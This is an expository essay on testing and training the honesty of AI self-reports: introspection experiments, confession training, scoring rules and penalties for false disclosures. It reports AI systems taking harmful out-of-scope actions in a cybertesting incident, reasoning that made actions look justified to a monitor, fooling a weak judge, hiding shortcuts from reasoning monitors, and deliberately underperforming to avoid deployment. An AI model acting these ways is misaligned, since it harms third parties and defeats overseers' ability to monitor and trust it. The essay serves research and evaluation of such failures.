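A model's stated preferences may match its choices only because both follow common sense. For example, a model that says it values quiet hotels and also picks them may have learned both habits from what people write about hotels. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models on random preferences, which a model can't guess from common sense. Atkinson and colleagues adopted the design.

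Each set of preferences belongs to a character, such as Prometheus choosing a hotel. The researchers randomly draw a weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes. The value of an option x is then

U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where pᵢ is the weight on attribute i, xᵢ is the option's figure for that attribute, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of the attribute's range. Suppose Prometheus has a weight of −100 on distance from the city center and 60 on room size, and the hotels are equal in everything else. Hotel A is 20% of the way along the range for distance and 50% of the way along the range for size, so these attributes contribute −20 + 30 = 10. Hotel B is at 60% and 90%, which gives −60 + 54 = −6. Prometheus prefers hotel A.

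During training, the model sees many such pairs with the correct choice, but never the attribute weights. In a separate session, the researchers ask the model how heavily it weighed each attribute. Its earlier choices are not in the conversation, so it can't work out the answer from them.

Atkinson and colleagues also calculate the weights that best explain the model's choices. Decision performance is the correlation of these weights with the ones the researchers set, and faithfulness is their correlation with the ones the model reports. After 1,000 training steps, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B had a decision performance of 0.82 but a faithfulness of only 0.25. By step 3,000, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences.

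A model can thus act reliably on preferences it describes badly. The smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well but never learned to report the implanted preferences faithfully. Two of them ended with negative faithfulness, meaning their reports tended to point the wrong way. Before any training on the characters, all but the smallest model were more faithful than chance, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports.

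Atkinson and colleagues then looked inside the model for evidence that its reports were grounded. If the same internal mechanism produces both the choices and the reports, the reports are probably grounded. They trained 32 pairs of adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model). Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one started from the later, faithful version of Qwen3-32B and the other from the earlier, unfaithful version.

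For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much each part contributed to the model's choices and how much it contributed to the model's reports. Attribution similarity measures how alike these two patterns are. It is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones (95% interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36).

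An intervention supported this result. The researchers switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, then tested the model on the other task. Unfaithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as faithful ones to recover the same share of the full adapter's effect.

The measure can't yet show conclusively whether a particular model is faithful. Scores varied widely among the faithful models, with a standard deviation of 0.26. If they followed a bell curve, about one in six would fall below the average for unfaithful models. Atkinson and colleagues therefore treat a high score as good evidence of faithfulness, but don't treat a low score as strong evidence against it. A model with a low score might even give correct reports that aren't grounded in its preferences. Every faithful adapter in this comparison also had the longer-trained base, so the extra training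 may explain some of the difference in scores. The preferences were simple sums of five attributes, and nobody knows whether the method would work for preferences acquired in ordinary training.

Faithfulness is easier to test than grounding because the test requires only the model's choices and reports. An outside tester could offer a commercial model many pairs of tasks, estimate its preferences from its choices, and ask it to describe those preferences. A low correlation between the estimates and the descriptions would contradict the claim that the model describes its preferences accurately. A high correlation would support that claim, but it would be evidence of introspection only if a similar model could not guess the preferences equally well.

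### Internal states that researchers implant

Lindsey tested a model's reports about internal states that might not show in its behavior. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. To find the pattern for "dust", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations in another conversation, a method called concept injection. In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.

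A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said it noticed a thought, and identified the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the injected word, because a model that has already started writing about dust could infer the injection from its own text. Lindsey tested many layers of the model and several injection strengths, and with the best combination, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one.

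These rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose half of all trials include an injection and the model says "yes" in 20% of them. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 3%, roughly the highest rate consistent with 100 clean trials, about 87% of its "yes" answers would be right. A "no" would lower the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%. A developer therefore could not cite a model's denial as evidence that nobody had tampered with it.

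Lindsey tested whether injection simply made the model more likely to say "yes" by asking unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no". The injections did not produce more "yes" answers to these questions. The wording of the main question did affect the model's answers. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the share of "yes" answers rose from 20% without an injection to 42% with one, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

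Even in a successful trial, the experiment verifies only part of the model's report. When the concept "constellations" was injected, the model correctly named it and added that Orion and the Big Dipper were "appearing vividly" in its processing. The experiment cannot confirm this second claim, and Lindsey warns that the model may invent such details.

Lindsey used the same technique to test claims about intention. When Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its claim therefore depended on its earlier internal state, as a grounded report should, but the claim was false because the model had not chosen the word.

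### Stricter controls in 2026

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. It must require privileged access, so that the input alone isn't enough to pass it. It must also show second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own internal states rather than merely using them. They compare this with a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. It could detect tampering reliably without monitoring itself in any richer sense, so accuracy can't establish second-order computation.

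Some earlier experiments failed even the first condition. In one by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), models learned from examples to predict labels calculated from their own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used only a basic numerical representation of the input text, and these did at least as well as the models. In a version where the labels were no longer linked to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

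Concept injection does meet the first condition, because the text is the same with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues object that an injection also puts the model in an unusual state, so a model could pass by detecting only that something is odd. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but included "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with a fair number of correct detections and few false alarms in ordinary trials. But they also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models failed to distinguish these trials from those with injections.

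This criticism doesn't invalidate Lindsey's measurements. Injections did cause the reports, and Claude raised no false alarms in the control trials. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude because they had no access to its activations, and they don't conclude that models lack introspection. But their criticism does undermine the stronger claim that a report of an injected thought shows the model is monitoring its own internal states. Anthropic could test that claim by running the "obsessed" trials on Claude and publishing how often it confuses them with injections.

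Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that noticing an internal anomaly can be introspection, provided that the report is grounded and doesn't depend on the model reading its own output. In a harder task, they gave the model a prompt containing ten labeled words and injected a concept at one of them or nowhere. The model had to name the position or say "none" in the first word of its answer. A general sense that something was odd would not identify the position. Three open-weight models named the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing among the positions.

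Zou and colleagues also found two groups of components. One affects whether the model reports a change, and the other helps determine which position it names. When the researchers redirected the second group's attention to another position, the models tended to name that position instead. This is good evidence that the reports are grounded, but both groups could still work like the simple alarm program that Singh and colleagues describe. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, also gave false alarms, naming a position in about 37% of the trials in which the researchers had injected nothing.

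*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no such ability in eight open-weight models. Ferrara altered parts of each model during ordinary benchmark questions and asked it whether anything had changed. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model's answer points more strongly to a change in a randomly chosen altered run than in a randomly chosen unaltered one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored about 0.5007.

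The information was present inside the models. In the two models that Ferrara examined most closely, a simple classifier reading the activations distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model trained to report such changes was right in all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials, so the test could detect this ability when a model had it. Another model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but was less confident when its activations had been altered. Reading the activations is therefore a more promising way for overseers to detect tampering than asking the model.

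Ferrara's models had between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, and Zou and colleagues' models were within that range, so size doesn't explain the different results. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength of injection that gave the best results and kept the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately, whereas Ferrara tested many kinds of alteration. A claim that a model "can detect changes to its internal state" should therefore specify the kind and strength of the change, the question, the possible answers, and the hit and false-alarm rates.

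### Stated judgment and conduct

People often ask models what they consider harmful, and developers may cite the answers as evidence of good values. A tester can check whether such an answer predicts behavior by giving the model a task that a harmful action would help it complete, and asking it in a separate session whether that action would be harmful. The sessions are separate so that the question can't influence the behavior.

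The UK AI Security Institute made this comparison after its July 2026 incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions outside the scope of its task that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards. In the replays described earlier, Mythos 5 often carried out attacks that it called harmful when the researchers asked it directly. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

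The model may well have judged the harm correctly, but the replays contradict the claim that a model will refrain from an action it recognizes as harmful. Interviewing the model about its values would not have revealed this, because it gave the right answers.

The replays don't show that the model believed it was harming anyone as it acted. During the task, it often reasoned that its targets were simulated, so its judgment may have changed with the context. Xiao and colleagues define dishonesty by comparing a statement with the model's judgment at the time, so the separate interview is only indirect evidence of dishonesty. Whether or not the model was dishonest, invalid reasoning of this kind can make its behavior harder to monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident that Anthropic analyzed, in which one of the company's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's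 behavior because the model's reasoning made its actions appear justified.

A developer can turn this comparison into a falsifiable claim, such as "When version V calls an action harmful in a separate session, it takes that action in at most 1% of runs." With 100 different situations, four or more harmful actions would contradict the claim. This rule would wrongly reject the claim about 2% of the time if the true rate were exactly 1%, and would detect a true rate of 5% about 74% of the time. The developer should also publish how many situations the model called harmful, because a model that rarely calls actions harmful could easily satisfy the claim.

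### Claims of conscious experience

Researchers can check a model's stated preferences against its choices, and its reports of injected concepts against the concepts they injected. But they have not agreed on any observation that would show a model is wrong when it says that it suffers, or that it feels nothing. A disclosure should therefore treat both claims as undecidable.

Researchers can also test whether a model's answer reflects what it internally treats as true. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked open-weight models from three families more than a hundred questions about consciousness and experience. The models consistently attributed consciousness to humans and denied it of themselves. Classifiers trained to detect beliefs from internal activations gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. This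 counts against these models secretly believing they are sentient, but a model could sincerely hold a false belief that it learned in training.

Researchers can also test how a model's statements about itself depend on its training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) traced such statements through models' training data, 66 checkpoints from early training, and three later stages. A chat program normally adds markers to indicate that an assistant is speaking. Without them, most of the self-description that the models had learned in later training did not appear, so it depended heavily on the chat format.

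These findings support the view that reports of experience are worthless as evidence. Training data contain countless human descriptions of inner life, and developers can train a model to affirm or deny having one. A model may therefore give the same answer whatever the facts are, as with Mythos 5.1's accounts of its circumstances. *Who Put the I in AI?* points out that critics have used this argument almost entirely against models that claim to be conscious, though it applies equally to models that deny it.

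*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports on 115 models that were asked about their preferences, allowed to write freely, and then surveyed about experience. Models prone to denial avoided the vocabulary of consciousness but often wrote about themes such as erasure and in-between spaces. The paper argues that training had suppressed the words but not the underlying tendency to write about the subject, and it questions whether to trust such models' reports about their intentions or safety. The themes are weak evidence of experience because they are common in fiction about machines. The worry about other reports is reasonable, but researchers can test many of them directly, and a trained answer about consciousness doesn't show that they are false.

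Others think that reports of experience could become informative. In 2023, Perez and Long proposed training models to answer questions about themselves that researchers can check, hoping that the models would then also be accurate on questions that researchers can't check. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) gives an example of a checkable question. Some models send each word through a few of many internal subnetworks, known as experts, and a researcher can ask which expert ranked highest for a particular word. With 256 experts, a guess would rarely be right, and the researcher can check the answer against records of the computation.

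The proposal depends on that accuracy carrying over. Geiping notes that the proposal's training questions concern facts an observer can verify, while the questions it ultimately aims to answer concern introspection. Researchers can partly test whether accuracy carries over by training a model on some kinds of checkable report and examining it on very different kinds. An early result was discouraging: models that Binder and colleagues trained to predict their own behavior did no better on related tests of self-knowledge. Newer models might do better, and broad success would be a reason to give their reports of experience some weight. Even then, accuracy about experts and preferences might not extend to experience, because nobody can check reports of experience.

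## Train models so that accurate self-reports are rewarded

Developers can influence a model's self-reports during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. If a coding model loses points for writing "I could not get the last test to pass" but not for writing "Done", it will learn to write "Done" even when a test fails.

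This can happen even if nobody means to punish admissions. Many training methods make a whole response more or less likely depending on whether the task succeeded. An admission of failure is part of a failed response, so training makes it less likely too. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* that this effect penalized admissions in all 517 groups of responses where it could arise. In a small pilot, they exempted admissions from this penalty, and the share of failures that models admitted rose by 19 percentage points on average.

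### Score confidence with the Brier score

Confidence is the easiest thing for a model to report about itself accurately, because some scoring rules provably favor the truth. Suppose a model attempts a task and reports p, the probability that it succeeded. The Brier score is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the model succeeded and 0 if it failed. The score is a loss, so lower is better. If the model's true chance of success is q, its expected loss is

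q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. A model that succeeds 70% of the time therefore has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if it reports 0.70. If it reports 0.95, its expected loss rises by 0.25² to about 0.27.

Other reasonable-looking rules reward exaggeration. If the loss were the absolute difference between p and o, the same model's expected loss would be 0.42 for reporting 0.70 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so training on that rule would teach it to claim certainty.

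The Brier score also rewards a model for telling easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose it succeeds on 95% of the easy half of its tasks and 45% of the hard half. Reporting 0.70 every time would match its overall success rate and give an average penalty of 0.21, but reporting 0.95 on the easy tasks and 0.45 on the hard ones would reduce the penalty to about 0.15.

A developer should not train on the Brier score alone, because a model could get a perfect score by failing every task on purpose and reporting 0. The developer can fix this by giving one point for success and subtracting the Brier loss. A model that succeeds with probability q and honestly reports q then earns an average of q − q(1 − q) = q² points per task. At a 70% success rate, that is 0.49 points, while failing on purpose and reporting 0 earns nothing.

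It takes many failures to contradict a report of 95% confidence. The decision rule for overclaiming works here too. If a model reports 95% confidence on each of 100 separate tasks, ten or more failures contradict its reports, with a false-alarm rate of 2.8%.

### Make guessing cost something

Many questions call for an answer or an "I don't know" rather than a probability. If a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", guessing can only help. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday but has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point by guessing a random date.

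A penalty changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining costs nothing. A model with probability q of being right expects q − c(1 − q) points from answering, which is positive only if

q > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, answering raises the model's expected score when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of three points raises the threshold to 75%, and nine points raises it to 90%. A developer can choose the threshold to suit the use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title.

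Even a tiny penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained from 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained from 52%. The older model has the higher accuracy score, but deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put the newer one ahead.

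Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that benchmarks AI models, built such a penalty into a test called AA-Omniscience. Its main index adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and leaves the score unchanged when a model abstains, so a score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models scored below zero. After its release in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 44.

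The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it does not answer correctly. This rate differs greatly between models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on the test, but its hallucination rate at maximum effort was 59%. In a ranking published before the firm updated the test's questions, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, 17%.

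These rates don't show how often a model's answers are wrong, because that also depends on its accuracy. If a model got half the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 59%, about 37% of the answers it gave would be wrong. At the same accuracy and a rate of 17%, about 15% would be wrong.

A low hallucination rate isn't enough to recommend a model either, since a model can get a perfect rate by never answering. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in that September ranking, 1%, and must have abstained from nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly. Training can produce something similar when abstaining isn't penalized and the reward depends on superficial features of the answer. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model trained this way learned to sound competent while committing to nothing, and the researchers' own diagnostic score failed to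 detect it. A grader therefore has to reward right answers enough to make a well-founded attempt worthwhile.

OpenAI argues that adding a few tests that penalize guessing will achieve little while hundreds of others reward it, so the main scoreboards would have to change too. The Artificial Analysis (2026) index of overall ability has moved a little in this direction, with 10% of its weight on accuracy in AA-Omniscience and 5% on avoiding hallucination. The 5% deters guessing more than its small weight suggests. If the firm calculates that part of the score by subtracting the hallucination rate from 100%, a model that answers half the questions correctly and abstains from a quarter would gain from another guess only if it were more than two-thirds likely to be right.

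### Admissions that the reward ignores

Feng and colleagues tested whether a model stays candid about its failures when its admissions are left out of the reward. They used an arithmetic puzzle in which a model has to combine four numbers to reach a target. They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model that already admitted about two-thirds of its failures, and trained it 20 times with the same procedure, rewarding only correct solutions.

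The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average share admitted hardly fell, and half of the models admitted a larger share than at the start. Training that ignored admissions therefore made the admission rate unpredictable but did not consistently lower it.

Very small differences changed the outcome. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer divided up the calculations, which affects rounding, and the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%. In another, they copied a half-trained model ten times and changed only the later random sampling. The copies ended with rates from 11% to 88%, though this was the widest spread in eight such tests.

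The same thing happened to the harmless phrase "Thanks for the question." Its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% when nothing in the training determined when to use it, but when a marker in the prompt determined this, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. So candor is likely to be more stable if the training specifies when a model should admit failure.

The experiments used puzzles and fairly small models, and smaller tests on two other model families did not show such a large spread. The results still give customers a reason to distrust an old honesty score after a developer retrains a model. The new version could match the old one on every ability benchmark but report far fewer of its failures, so the developer should repeat the honesty test for each version.

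As a partial remedy, Feng and colleagues also penalized models for drifting from the starting model's behavior on failed attempts. The penalty cut the spread in admission rates by about half in the small model and by two-thirds in a larger one. In the larger model, it also reduced false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures. The small model solved fewer puzzles as a result. Rewarding admissions directly is simpler, but a model has to produce some admissions for training to reinforce. In their programming tests, direct reward could not bring admissions back once they had disappeared from the model's sampled responses.

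### How OpenAI trained a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in rewarding admissions directly, using a version of GPT-5 Thinking. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt as usual, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A new message asks the model for a "confession". This second output lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.
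3. A separate AI judge scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
4. That score affects only the training of the confession. It never raises or lowers the reward for the answer.

A model that cheats on a programming test can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. The judge assesses the evidence in the confession, so it doesn't need to be told in advance whether the model cheated. OpenAI expects a true account to be easier to support than an invented one.

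OpenAI then tested the model on tasks unlike those in its training. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports 12 evaluations, covering instructions, jailbreaks, factual accuracy and an impossible task (writing a program that takes essentially no time to run). In 11 of them, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved.

OpenAI's headline result is a 4.4% rate of "false negatives", averaged across the evaluations. This is the share of all cases in which the model both failed to comply and did not confess. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of failures that went unconfessed, which could be much higher. A 4.4% rate would mean that the model left about 9% of its failures unconfessed if it failed in half of all cases, and 44% if it failed in a tenth. A developer that publishes such a figure should also give the failure rate for each evaluation, as with the two denominators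 in OverclaimBench.

### A judge that the model could fool

OpenAI tested whether a model that learns to fool the grader of its answers also learns to fool the judge of its confessions, using the same weak judge for both. The model had to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its real length, and the judge increasingly accepted answers that failed the task.

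The confessions improved over the same period. By the end, the model admitted nearly every failure, including the trick with the labels.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing the expected reward for each choice. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a trick. The trick has the higher expected reward. In the confession, denying the trick might again fool the judge 50% of the time. But an honest admission can point to the trick, which makes it easy to confirm, so it will probably convince the judge more often than a denial would and have a higher expected reward.

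According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its own mistake. If so, confessions will be least reliable for the faults that users most need help finding, since a model that fails to detect a bug in its program will report that the program works.

The finding also makes it harder to say what the training achieved. If the model rarely lied in its confessions, the training had few lies to remove. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the main change was that it more often named the instruction it had broken instead of writing that it was unsure. That is useful to a reader, but the model could have improved this way by becoming more thorough without becoming more honest. A better test would start with a model that lies in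 its confessions and measure whether training stops it. The word-count experiment comes closest, because the model learned its trick during training.

Results on deliberate underperformance got worse after the newer training. In that evaluation, the model had a reason to fail because a high score would prevent its deployment. Barak and colleagues found that most of the missed confessions were borderline, in that the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to keep its score down. That omitted reason is the most important information for assessing a claim that a model "cannot" do something.

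They also warn that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. Its written reasoning can reveal such problems, so they regard confessions and written reasoning as complementary.

### Google's accidental penalty on reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which the reward discouraged candor because a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa use the run to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

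Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts left out of its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number left out roughly quadrupled.

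In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. However, Google compared only two runs, and the experiments by Feng and colleagues show how much results can vary between identical training runs.

OpenAI reported a related problem in March 2025. *CoT Monitoring* describes rewarding a model partly on the verdict of a monitor that read its reasoning. A small amount of this training made the model more capable and better behaved, but *The Most Forbidden Technique* explains that with more of it, models learn to hide their intent. A developer that stops checking after the early improvement will see only the benefit, which makes the method tempting.

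### Penalize false reports instead of admissions

A penalty can make reports more accurate if it applies only to reports that a checker finds to be false. Suppose a model has taken a shortcut and can either admit or deny it. Five quantities determine which pays better:

- d, the chance that the checker catches a false denial;
- f, the chance that it wrongly rejects an honest admission;
- c, the penalty for a report that it rejects;
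- g, the extra reward for a denial, because the work looks better;
- m, any penalty for the admission itself.

On average, admitting the shortcut costs fc + m, while denying it earns g − dc. Admitting it pays better if

(d − f) × c > g + m

If the checker catches 30% of false denials, wrongly rejects 5% of honest admissions, and a denial earns one extra point, the penalty for a report judged false has to exceed four points for honesty to score higher on average. Adding a one-point penalty for admissions would raise that threshold to eight. The same reasoning applies to a company that risks a fine if it discloses a fault.

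In Google's run, the model could lose reward for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning (m was positive) but not for leaving one out (c was zero), so silence always earned more reward. OpenAI's method separates the two rewards, which sets both g and m to zero. Admitting a fault then earns more reward whenever d is greater than f.

Training can still reward denial when a fault is subtle. If a judge would catch a hidden flaw 1% of the time but misunderstand an honest explanation of it 5% of the time, denial earns more reward on average, however large the penalty. Confession training should therefore work best for faults that are easy to confirm once someone points them out. It offers less protection against a model capable enough to predict what its judge will miss.

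Developers can reward accurate reports more reliably by giving the checker evidence that the model does not control. For a coding agent, the checker can compare the agent's final message with the log of commands it ran. Developers can also plant flaws and tell the checker which ones an honest report should mention. The checker has to reject invented faults too, or the model will learn to add "I may have made mistakes" to everything.

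OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behavior without preventing it. To discourage shortcuts, a developer can penalize those it finds in the solution or the log, as long as the penalty is the same whether or not the model confessed. It can also use confessions to find and repair faulty tests, so that later runs are not rewarded for exploiting them. But if it uses a confession to lower the reward for that same run, it is again penalizing the model for confessing.

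### Honesty that depends on the grader

A model trained this way might learn to be honest only when it expects someone to grade its honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested models from the development of OpenAI's o3. The researchers trained some copies to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty, and other copies to believe the reverse. They then gave the models a programming task in which keeping a promise made it harder to succeed.

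A version from early in reinforcement learning behaved much the same under both beliefs. A later version responded much more to them, and its rate of broken promises dropped to 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern held in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a log. According to the paper, such a model might keep its promises only because it infers that someone is currently grading honesty.

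A request for a confession makes that inference easy, so honest confessions are weak evidence that the model's ordinary messages are honest. OpenAI found that its model would admit in a confession to things it had hidden in the answer. A customer who sees only the answer doesn't benefit from the confession. A developer that advertises an honest model should state whether it tested the model's answers or its confessions.

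*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two outputs more completely. It trains the honest reporter as an adapter that is switched off while the main model works. This prevents the training from making the main model worse at its tasks, but also from making the main model's own messages more honest.

A developer can test whether a model's honesty depends on what it is told about grading by running the same tasks with different descriptions of the grader. The developer might then claim that "version V reports at least 90% of the failures in its log, whether the prompt says that the grader rewards honesty or finished work". An outside tester could disprove this claim by finding a clearly lower rate under either description.

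## Make false disclosures costly for developers

The arithmetic that decides whether an honest report pays off for a model in training also applies to the company that trains it. Suppose a false claim earns a developer an extra profit of G. Let p be the chance that someone tests the claim, w the test's power, and F the penalty if the test contradicts the claim. On average, the false claim loses money if

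p × w × F > G

If a model overclaims in 10% of runs, rather than the at most 5% claimed earlier, a test of 100 runs has about a 55% chance of showing that the claim is false. If outsiders test one in five such claims, the chance of exposing this one is 0.2 × 0.55, or 11%, so the penalty has to be about nine times the gain to deter the developer. For a developer that expects an extra $10 million from the claim, that is about $91 million.

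| Share of claims tested | Runs per test | Chance of exposing the false claim | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 11% | 9.1 times the gain |
| 20% | 300 | 19% | 5.4 times the gain |
| 100% | 100 | 55% | 1.8 times the gain |
| 100% | 300 | 93% | 1.1 times the gain |

More testing is often more practical than larger penalties, because courts and legislatures limit fines and a company can't pay more than it has. Testing is more likely when any customer can check a claim. If five customers each had an independent 20% chance of running the 100-run test, at least one would expose the false claim 44% of the time, and a penalty of 2.3 times the gain would be enough. The penalty can include refunds and lost business as well as fines.

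### Re-test before imposing a penalty

Some honest developers will fail a test by bad luck. Suppose outsiders test 200 claims of "at most 5%". The true rate is 10% for 20 of them, which makes those claims false, and exactly 5% for the other 180. The 100-run test will contradict about 11 of the false claims and five of the true ones, so nearly a third of the developers facing a penalty will have told the truth.

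Giving only those 16 claims a second test of 300 runs on new tasks nearly removes this problem. A claim that is only just true fails both tests about 0.08% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the first test alone. The combined power falls only from 55% to 51%, so the penalty needed rises from 9.1 to 9.8 times the gain. These figures assume the two tests' errors are independent. A grader that misreads honest reports in the first test would do so again in the second, so the second test should use a different grader, preferably a person.

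### Why penalties encourage vague claims

A developer can avoid a penalty by publishing nothing that a test could contradict. Larger fines give it more reason to replace a testable claim like "at most 5%" with a vague one like "our model reports its work honestly." A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raised this objection to the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The reader thought the ban would lead companies to avoid the subject, and that saying nothing would probably be safest.

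Honest developers have a reason to be vague too. With a penalty of $91 million, a developer whose claim is only just true would lose about $510,000 on average through false alarms. It would publish the figure only if customers valued the precision at more than that. The second test cuts this expected loss to about $16,000, which makes precise claims much safer for honest developers but doesn't make vague ones less attractive.

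A regulator or large customer could prevent vague disclosures by requiring every developer to state its overclaiming rate on a named set of tasks, along with the decision rule. Each required field has to be narrow, because a developer could fill in one called "honesty" with a vague sentence.

Readers can also treat an omitted figure as bad news. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why this can force companies to disclose. For example, five developers might have models that overclaim in 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20% of runs. If none publishes its rate, customers assume the average, 7.8%, so the three best developers gain by publishing. Customers then assume that the remaining two average 15%, so the developer at 10% publishes too. Customers can then work out the last developer's rate from its silence.

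The argument depends on penalties for false figures, since otherwise the worst developer would claim 1%. It also assumes that publishing costs little, that customers notice the omission, and that every developer knows its rate. Suppose each developer has a 50% chance of never having measured it. Some silent developers now have good models, and customers who reason correctly will expect a silent developer's rate to be about 9.9%. The developers at 10% and 20% then both do better by staying silent, and the worst model's rate appears to be about half what it is. If a rule required every developer to run the test, silent developers could no longer pass as ones that had never measured their rate.

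If a developer won't publish a rate, a customer can treat that silence as bad news and decline to buy the product, but the developer's claim is still "undecidable" without the figure.

A lighter penalty for developers that promptly correct false claims would also help, because a developer that expects the full penalty for admitting an error has a reason to keep quiet. The reduction should apply only if the developer corrects the claim before learning that a test has contradicted it. The reduced penalty should also be at least as large as the developer's gain from the false claim. Otherwise, a developer could publish an inflated score at launch, when most customers are choosing a model, correct it a month later, and still profit.

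### The Workado case

US regulators have already penalized a company for a precise claim about an AI system's accuracy. Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a program meant to detect AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive business practices, alleged in a complaint that independent testing had found the program just 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

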